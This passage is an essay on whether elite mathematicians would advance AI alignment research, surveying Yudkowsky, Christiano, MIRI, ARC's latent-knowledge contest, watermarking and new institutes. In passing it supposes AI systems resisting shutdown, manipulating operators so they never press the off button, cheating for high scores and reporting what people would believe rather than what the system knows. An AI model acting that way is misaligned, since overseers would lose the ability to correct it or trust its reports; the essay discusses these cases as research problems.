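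**Choice of field.** If these mathematicians chose a field where others could easily see their talent over one where humanity needed them more, they may care too much about recognition to spend years on a problem where they might have nothing to show. But the long-term studies of gifted children suggest that their interests and the balance of their abilities have a lot to do with the fields they enter, and most future mathematicians choose the subject long before anyone offers them a job in alignment. Only about a quarter of the Olympiad medallists worked in university mathematics, so many people with similar talent chose something else. This is the weakest of the three reasons, and none of those studies measured a desire for recognition.

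Yudkowsky argues that alignment requires the ability to notice fatal problems in a plan without anyone pointing them out. He thinks this ability is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it, and he says he doesn't know how to teach it.

The force of this last reason depends on how rare the ability is. Take a mathematician 4 standard deviations above average, and assume as before a correlation of 0.5 between mathematics and the second skill. If an organisation hired eight such people for $40 million, its chances would be roughly as follows:

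| How many people have the needed ability | Chance that one such mathematician has it | Chance that at least one of eight has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 740 | 12% | 65% |
| 1 in a million | 0.07% | 0.6% |

In the first case, the money looks well spent. In the second, the spending almost certainly fails, even though each mathematician is still more than 700 times as likely as a random person to have the ability. Yudkowsky probably has something like the second case in mind, since he writes that nobody else had produced a list like his, but he gives no independent estimate of how rare the ability is.

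He adds that the recruits probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good work from bad, and that the people paying them couldn't tell either. Schraagen's experimenters fit the first point, because their plans for the taste study were logical but impractical. But the historian who knew little about Lincoln came close to a specialist's understanding in under two hours of careful reading. Philosophy offers some hope about judging the work. Carlsmith points out that philosophers often agree on which arguments are good even when they disagree about the answers.

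Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have a better chance of making central contributions than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read. He would have somewhat more hope in credibly promising to pay a large sum to anyone after they do good work, and keeping that separate from funding people who might do good work later.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

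Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* disputes several assumptions behind item 40, though it doesn't discuss the item itself. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right the first time they run a sufficiently dangerous system, but argues that they can learn from experiments before then, since researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and learn from trial and error. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment research at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He said that people can already try repeatedly to oversee systems more capable than humans and to understand their internal workings. Wiblin objected that success with current systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

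If Christiano and Shah are right, Yudkowsky's point about feedback applies to a smaller part of the field. Christiano also thinks that checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in almost every area of research. He made this point about proposals from AI systems, but if it holds for people's ideas too, an organisation could find the few good contributors among its recruits. His claim is most doubtful for conceptual research.

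Christiano accepts two points that should worry a mathematician. He expects the highest-level questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can build profitable AI products without solving alignment and so won't be forced to notice their errors. He also observes that researchers in other fields usually choose problems that seem just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it is important, without making sure it was solvable. A mathematician's record partly reflects skill at choosing questions, which is less useful to someone who has to work on a particular question however unpromising it looks.

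The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to item 40 in *On AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that paying one genius $5 million might be better than paying 25 ordinary researchers $200,000 each, even if the genius is unlikely to succeed. Someone chosen for understanding how hard the problem is may at least avoid making things worse. But he also sees a danger that the genius will discover, and perhaps share, ways to make AI systems more powerful. He considers this the real point of disagreement and doesn't know which side is right. A test of ability can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns what talented people would choose to do.

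Mowshowitz doubts that paying for results afterwards would solve the problem of motivation. Someone with a 1 percent chance of winning a $5 million prize would earn $50,000 on average for what may be several years of work.

He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about teaching the missing ability. He connects it with the habit of looking for ways a plan could go wrong, which security experts call security mindset, and reports that he used to lack it and acquired some by following Yudkowsky's examples. Most of the eight DeepMind researchers thought people could make progress without generating all the arguments themselves. They were divided over Yudkowsky's related claim that a core alignment researcher must be able to write a list like his unprompted. Christiano rejected that claim and pointed to a report from his own organisation that describes at least ten difficulties of comparable importance.

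### Raw power and consistency

A later forum post, *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, starts from item 40 and tries to say what the missing ability is. Its author divides intelligence into two clusters:

- **"IQ"** is roughly what intelligence tests measure, such as the size of working memory, speed and accuracy in handling its contents, and the ability to spot patterns.
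- **"COWM"**, for "consistency of world model", is the ability to build a deep picture of some subject over a long time and notice even small contradictions in it. It includes finding the right categories for a problem and the points on which it turns.

The first ability mostly helps people generate ideas, while the second helps them reject bad ones. For example, a researcher strong in the first might think of 20 definitions of corrigibility in an afternoon, and one strong in the second might notice that all 20 fail for the same reason. The author thinks John von Neumann and Tao are near the human maximum on the first ability, and Einstein and perhaps Yudkowsky are near it on the second. The author suspects that alignment mainly lacks the second ability, but that training could improve it a great deal, especially in people who score very highly on the first.

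This split has no psychometric validation. The author offers no test for the second ability and relies on impressions of a few famous people. Validating it would require a test that gives a person similar scores on different days, measures more than general mental ability, and predicts good research better than an intelligence test alone. A commenter on the post instead divides intelligence into cleverness and a kind of wisdom that may be partly a matter of personality, and thinks that wisdom shapes how people generate ideas as well as how they check them.

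The forecasting tournaments offer some indirect evidence that noticing one's own errors matters separately from reasoning ability. Forecasters who were more open to contrary evidence tended to be more accurate, but so did those who scored high on reasoning tests, and the two traits may often go together. Great mathematicians are probably good at noticing contradictions, since a single one ruins a proof, but some may notice them much more readily among precise statements than among vague ones.

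### Is the problem philosophical?

Between about 2012 and 2014, MIRI often told people that alignment was more a problem of mathematics than of programming. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done research there, thinks it is more a problem of philosophy than of mathematics. He thinks the field has barely begun to address basic questions such as what values are, and that someone who deals only with tidy mathematical or experimental questions is like a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

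He thinks the work calls for unusual patience, because researchers have to keep a large question open for years and treat even their most basic concepts as provisional. He recommends that beginners practise by inventing complete proposals for a safe AI system and then finding the fundamental reason each one can't work. He doubts that experienced researchers can simply point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. The best test he can suggest is to pay people for one to four years of independent investigation, which is expensive.

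Mathematicians already do some of this work. Benson-Tilsen alludes to Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze to illustrate how rarely people examine conceptual foundations for years. Both rebuilt large parts of their subject around new concepts. Benson-Tilsen's description may rule out people who are merely quick at solving problems, but it fits some of the best mathematicians.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, makes a related distinction between legible and illegible problems. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release a system with a legible problem until somebody has solved it, but they may release one with an illegible problem without realising that anything is wrong. Dai concludes that work on legible problems may do little good, or even bring forward the release of a dangerous system,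 and that making illegible problems legible is more valuable.

If a company knows that its system sometimes disables its off button, it will probably hold the system back, and an engineer who fixes the fault removes a reason for delay. If the system also subtly influences its operators so that they never want to press the button, the company may not see a problem. Explaining that problem clearly might then do more good than fixing the button.

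Dai's distinction concerns which work is most useful, not who can do it, but if he is right, mathematicians could do harm by choosing the problems that suit them best. Experienced programmers tended to reuse a familiar method in a new language when a different method would have been better, and mathematicians may similarly be drawn to questions that someone has already made precise. They could also help a great deal by stating problems exactly, which is one way to make them legible.

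### The case for mathematicians

Mathematicians invent definitions as well as proving theorems, and a good definition can turn a vague question into one with an answer. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. Nobody could prove that no such procedure existed, because "mechanical procedure" had no exact meaning. Alan Turing defined it in terms of an imagined machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed list of rules. He then proved that no such machine could decide every case.

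No proof could show that Turing's machine captured what people meant by a mechanical procedure. Logicians came to accept that it did partly because other definitions that looked completely different turned out to describe exactly the same set of procedures. Nobody has found a convincing counterexample since. So conceptual work can be checked even without an experiment or a proof. Corrigibility has nothing comparable yet, but researchers would have good reason for confidence if several independent attempts to define it arrived at the same definition.

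Mathematicians have had a smaller success of this kind in alignment. The problem was whether two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single game of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes, because the other is doing the same.

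In simple models, as alkjash explains, a result from mathematical logic called Löb's theorem provides a way out. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The argument goes like this:

1. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each will find it, and so both will cooperate.
2. The programs' system of logic is strong enough to prove step 1.
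3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement.
4. There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate, so both find it and cooperate.

Researchers turned a vague question about trust into a theorem, but it applies only to programs built in this way. The two-banknote problem has been harder to solve, perhaps because it's less clear what a solution should achieve.

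alkjash adds that alignment is a network of many problems. Some of them, such as making sure that training instils a chosen set of preferences, are technical, while deciding which preferences to instil belongs more to moral philosophy. Human researchers may soon contribute mainly taste, meaning the ability to select the right questions and formalise them well, and alkjash thinks that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. That claim goes further than the evidence. alkjash also considers acting effectively in the world a fairly easy skill compared with algebraic geometry, which is hard to reconcile with the chemists who did no better than students at planning Soviet agriculture.

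alkjash compares alignment to the Second World War, when mathematicians made essential contributions to the atomic bomb, codebreaking, ballistics, the planning of military operations and game theory. Much of this work was far from pure mathematics, but most of it had a definite test of success, such as whether a decoded message made sense or a shell landed near its target. It was therefore closer to what Carlsmith calls normal science, though game theory also required new definitions of what it means to play well. The comparison is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the mathematicians who succeeded.

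The British research agency ARIA, in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, gives a different reason to recruit mathematicians. It expects ordinary testing to become unreliable because an advanced AI system may find and exploit situations that no human has experienced or can understand. A proof could cover situations that nobody thought to test, but researchers would need a mathematical model of the world, including the conditions in which people flourish. The proof can guarantee safe behavior only within that model, so people would still have to judge whether the model leaves out anything important.

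Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites his fellow mathematicians into the field with a list of open problems. A related online collection contains computer-checked proofs and verdicts on submitted solutions, so newcomers who work on these problems get the kind of clear feedback they are used to. But the verdicts cover only whether a solution is correct, and a computer can't check whether the theorem brings anyone closer to a safe system.

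*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Xiaoyu He, argues that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". He also observes that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". A list of well-posed problems could draw more mathematicians into alignment research, but it could also give them a comfortable way to avoid the parts that nobody has yet stated clearly.

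## The record so far of mathematicians in alignment research

Mathematicians have worked on alignment for more than a decade, but the record consists of individual cases. Most of these mathematicians chose to enter the field, and nobody seems to have compared them with equally able people from other backgrounds. The cases can therefore show that some mathematicians do good alignment work, but not how many others would or whether mathematics was the reason.

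### MIRI's mathematical agenda

By its own account, MIRI spent 2013 to 2018 on foundational mathematical problems that it considered relevant to alignment, and ran a series of workshops for researchers. This work included the theorem about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. It also included several 2014 papers on decision theory and logical uncertainty, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists among that year's highlights.

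Logical uncertainty is doubt about a statement that logic already makes true or false, such as whether some very distant digit of π is a 7. Most people would put the chance at 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, and every digit follows from the definition of π. An AI system that reasons about its own code would constantly face this kind of uncertainty.

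*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and two colleagues, treats the probability of a statement as the price, in an imaginary market, of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. A reasoner's prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

If the reasoner kept pricing tickets for "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell one for each digit. The trader would collect 30 cents every time and pay out $1 for about one digit in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per ticket. To stop this, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

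Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner can meet this standard, and that many other sensible properties follow from it. This was conceptual progress because it turned a vague question about reasonable belief into a definition that other people can examine. But their reasoner needs an impractical amount of computing time, and they could not guarantee how soon its probabilities would become good. The work has had no obvious effect on how companies build AI systems.

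MIRI has since changed course and now mainly tries to halt the development of increasingly general AI models by talking to policymakers. In a strategy update in January 2024, it said it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement is about speed, so it doesn't settle whether the mathematicians chose the wrong problems, whether the problems are just very hard, or whether people with other training would have got further. MIRI's experience does count against the hope that a small group of able mathematicians could settle the foundations of alignment in a few years.

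### A contest in conceptual work

In early 2022, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, its name for the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The contest is the closest thing the field has had to a public work-sample test.

In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, although the screen looks normal. People want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

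They can train the system on cases where they already know the answer. The difficulty is that a system could learn either of two habits from those cases:

- reporting what it has worked out about the diamond;
- reporting what a person watching the screen would believe.

The two habits produce different answers only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training.

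Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the first habit. ARC then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method would produce the second. If a contestant proposed adding more cameras, for instance, ARC could imagine a thief who fools all of them. The contest was conceptual research with unusually quick feedback. It should have suited mathematicians, who are used to testing claims on extreme cases.

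According to the EA Crux Project, a machine-compiled wiki, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and the problem remains unsolved. The prizes therefore went to partial ideas. These totals do not show how many entrants were mathematicians or how well the mathematicians did compared with other entrants.

A contest of this size could answer that question, at least roughly. If 40 of 197 entrants were mathematicians, and each had a 40 percent chance of winning something compared with 20 percent for everyone else, there would be about a three in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An organisation that repeated the contest could record each entrant's training and hide the names from the judges. That would cost far less than hiring eight famous mathematicians for $40 million. The result would apply only to people who volunteer to try alignment, but recruiters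 have to choose among those people.

### Theorists at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano is probably the best example in favour of recruiting mathematicians. He won a silver medal at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad and trained in theoretical computer science. At OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then train the system to give answers that the second model rates highly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin calls the method a key technique behind ChatGPT.

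Researchers could test that method within days by training a system and looking at what it did. Christiano now argues that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any proposed remedy. His main job is leading ARC, which Wiblin describes as working on a theoretical backup plan in case current methods fail completely. So Christiano's most widely used contribution came from work with fast feedback, and he is still trying to solve the more theoretical problem.

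The New York Times profiled Mike Winer, a theorist at ARC, in November 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold the article. Winer won a $150,000 national science prize and took master's courses in his first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was about to join the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study when he began reading about a new chatbot in early 2023. He was distressed for several months about what AI would soon be able to do, then called a childhood friend who worked at ARC. In 2024, he gave up physics and joined ARC, which has eight employees.

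ARC wants to estimate the probability of a disaster too rare for any test to catch. It starts from the idea that if a coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. Likewise, if a model does something unexpected, the explanation lies in the trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

An invented example shows why such an explanation would be useful. Imagine a model that does something disastrous only when 30 internal switches are all on, and that each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. The probability of disaster is

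(1/2)³⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.07 billion

A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of producing even one disaster. Someone who understood the switches could calculate the risk without running any tests. If they found that two switches always go on together, only 29 would be independent and the estimated risk would double. Real models have no such simple switches, and ARC is trying to invent mathematics that would make this kind of estimate possible for them.

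Winer has tested his ideas on simplified networks of numbers that behave a little like AI models but are much smaller. Researchers can check estimates for networks this small by brute force, so part of the problem has the kind of feedback mathematicians are used to. It is harder to check whether a method that works on small networks will also work on a model that can plan or deceive.

Winer estimates a 50 percent chance that people will lose control of powerful AI within five years, a 22 percent chance that most people will die as a result, and a 1 percent chance that ARC will help prevent the catastrophe. He told visiting mathematicians that even a 1 percent chance probably matters more than anything else they could do.

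These are one person's guesses, and they are more about the project than the people. Even if ARC fails, as Winer expects, its mathematicians may have been the best available. ARC also looks specifically for people with a strong mathematics background, according to its entry on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. This range restriction makes ARC's results a poor guide to how much mathematical strength matters.

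### A complexity theorist at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 and spent two years working with OpenAI to find out what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. In a lecture in November 2022, he described his main project, a watermark for text, which is a hidden statistical signal showing that a particular AI model wrote it.

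A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) Aaronson replaced the random choice with one that only looks random. A secret key and the last few words together determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The program then picks the word with the highest value of

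*r*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that word. Each word still comes up with probability *p*, so a reader notices nothing.

When two words are equally likely, this rule picks the one with the larger *r*. Anyone with the key will find that the chosen words have an average *r* of about 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for words written by a person. Over 100 such choices, that gap is nearly six times the typical variation due to chance.

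Aaronson acknowledged that the watermark has limits. It gives no signal where only one word is possible, and anyone can remove it by having another program rephrase the text. OpenAI built a prototype but did not put it into ChatGPT while he was there.

Aaronson's success fits the theory of identical elements well. Numbers that look random but come from a secret key are a standard subject in his field, and the problem had definite tests: the text must not get worse, and the signal must be detectable. The problem concerned the misuse of AI, such as students handing in essays they did not write, rather than making a system pursue what its developers intend.

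In a later interview, Aaronson recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, encouraged his work on watermarks but also wanted a formal account of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had no progress to report on that account. This is weak evidence about his ability, since nobody else has found a good answer either. But it is a clear example of an outstanding theorist quickly finding a useful problem with a test of success, while making no progress on a question without one.

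### From the Fields Medal to a new institute

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links geometry and number theory. At a press conference after the award, he announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared this to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

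Accounts differ about what Tsimerman did next. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, says that he took leave from his university to work at OpenAI. But Jackson, in the German newspaper interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, says that Tsimerman founded an institute instead of taking the job.

He announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in early September. His co-founder is Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-wrote *Logical Induction* and now works at the University of California, Berkeley. The first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The institute's stated aim is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI and to encourage ways to deal with them. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the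 San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people who build the most advanced models. Jackson says it is also recruiting theorists from computer science, physics and other fields.

The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results yet. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an organisation run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. When speed matters, its members will publish in lecture notes or blogs without waiting for peer review. Tsimerman wants to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside an AI system what the system has learned and how it makes decisions. ARC is working on a closely related question.

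Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable when they don't know the answers. He is right about mathematicians, but in their own field they usually know what would count as an answer. Tsimerman has done at least one piece of work without that advantage. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2025, classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. It contains scenarios and distinctions instead of theorems, so a recruiter could read it as a sample of his conceptual work.

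Yudkowsky suspected that leading mathematicians might care too much about recognition for this kind of work. Tsimerman says that MAISI's members aren't interested in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before MAISI opened. But his example is a weak test of Yudkowsky's suspicion, because he had already won the highest honour in his field.

Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman left mathematics because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he did not see much future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoys. The second reason could change who enters alignment. Until recently, a successful mathematician had to give up a promising career to work on alignment, which probably selected for people with a strong interest in the problem. If AI makes that career less attractive, more mathematicians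 may move to alignment because they need something else to do, and they may do better or worse than those who moved earlier.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel, though he doesn't consider himself an expert on AI risk. He agrees that mathematicians' training suits them to contribute, but reports Tsimerman's view that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. He argues that mathematicians should try anyway, because if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct for a world population of just over eight billion, but nobody has measured how much mathematicians could reduce the risk.

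A semester may also be too short to find out who is good at this work. Benson-Tilsen thought a fair trial would take one to four years. MAISI could still learn something useful if it kept a complete list of its visitors, including those who went back to their old research, and asked outside researchers to judge everyone's work without seeing the names.

### What training programmes look for

Other organisations are recruiting mathematicians too. The Fields Institute in Toronto has two-year postdoctoral posts in the mathematics of AI safety, with research on the theory of how neural networks learn and represent information. The University of Sydney's mathematical research institute ran a seminar programme in late 2025 because, according to its organisers, many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". One of its main aims was to state guiding questions,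 which is the part of the work that Dai and Benson-Tilsen consider most valuable. Some of the organisers are mathematicians, so at least a few mathematicians were attempting this part, although any who need others to state the questions first are not yet doing it.

The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) come from cryptography and other fields where, the institute says, researchers have turned "seemingly murky concepts into precise definitions". Cryptography is a good precedent because it made the vague idea of secrecy precise. In the 1980s, theorists began to define a secure code by a game in which an opponent picks two messages, sees one of them in code, and tries to tell which it is. The code is secure if no opponent with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. People can now prove that a code meets this definition, given an assumption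 about which calculations are hard. Like Turing's machine, this definition came from people with mathematical training, although the field took many years to find out which definitions worked.

MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London, has trained far more people than any of these institutes. MATS looks for "deep mathematical maturity" in applicants to its theory track, which covers questions about agency and trust that it thinks experiments alone may not answer. Abram Demski, one of the mentors, writes in his MATS description that someone with excellent mathematical depth but no philosophy could be an acceptable fit, but might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. This is one experienced researcher's view, and it matches the earlier guess that conceptual work needs both kinds of ability.

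According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, Anthropic advertised two separate four-month fellowships in October 2026. The first is for mathematicians, physicists, biologists and engineers. The second is for people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who will work on problems without a single checkable answer. Both fellowships aim to improve how Claude, the company's AI model, reasons, so they are not alignment posts in the usual sense. Still, Anthropic did not list mathematics among the relevant fields for conceptual problems. The division reflects the company's expectations, not a comparison of how the two groups perform.

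A programme with good records could compare mathematicians with its other researchers. MATS has supported more than 630 researchers, who have co-written over 215 papers with more than 17,000 citations. In an earlier call for applicants, MATS reported that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. These figures combine people of every background, so they can't show whether the mathematicians did better. They also measure quantity and persistence more than quality. Somebody can stay in the field for years without having a good idea, and papers on popular topics get cited more than papers on neglected ones.

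With 630 people, MATS would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.11 between mathematical credentials and the quality of later research, well below the 0.17 that range restriction could leave among strong mathematicians. Quality would be hard to measure. For conceptual work, several experienced researchers would have to rate each person's best paper without knowing who wrote it, and such ratings may be unreliable. MATS tells applicants that it accepts technical researchers without machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. Its alumni therefore differ more in background than ARC's eight employees do, which makes MATS a good place for such a study.

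### When AI systems do the mathematics

The value of mathematical talent may also be changing, because AI systems now do research-level mathematics. Reese Pathak, a statistician who visited ARC, spent weeks studying hundreds of new results published by OpenAI and couldn't follow some of the proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, reports that outside mathematicians ran the proof through software that checks every step, and that it passed. AI has so far done less well at research that can't be checked this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers in two case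 studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Winer's own work suggests a similar division of labour. He asked ChatGPT to prove or disprove a conjecture he couldn't prove, and told it not to use tricks that got around the spirit of the problem. He supplied the question and judged whether an answer was worth having, while ChatGPT searched for the proof. If this division lasts, an alignment team will have less need for people who find proofs quickly, and more for people who can choose a definition and notice when a correct theorem misses the point. An olympiad medal is better evidence of the first ability than of the second. Two case studies are very limited evidence, though, and AI systems may soon get better at judging research too.
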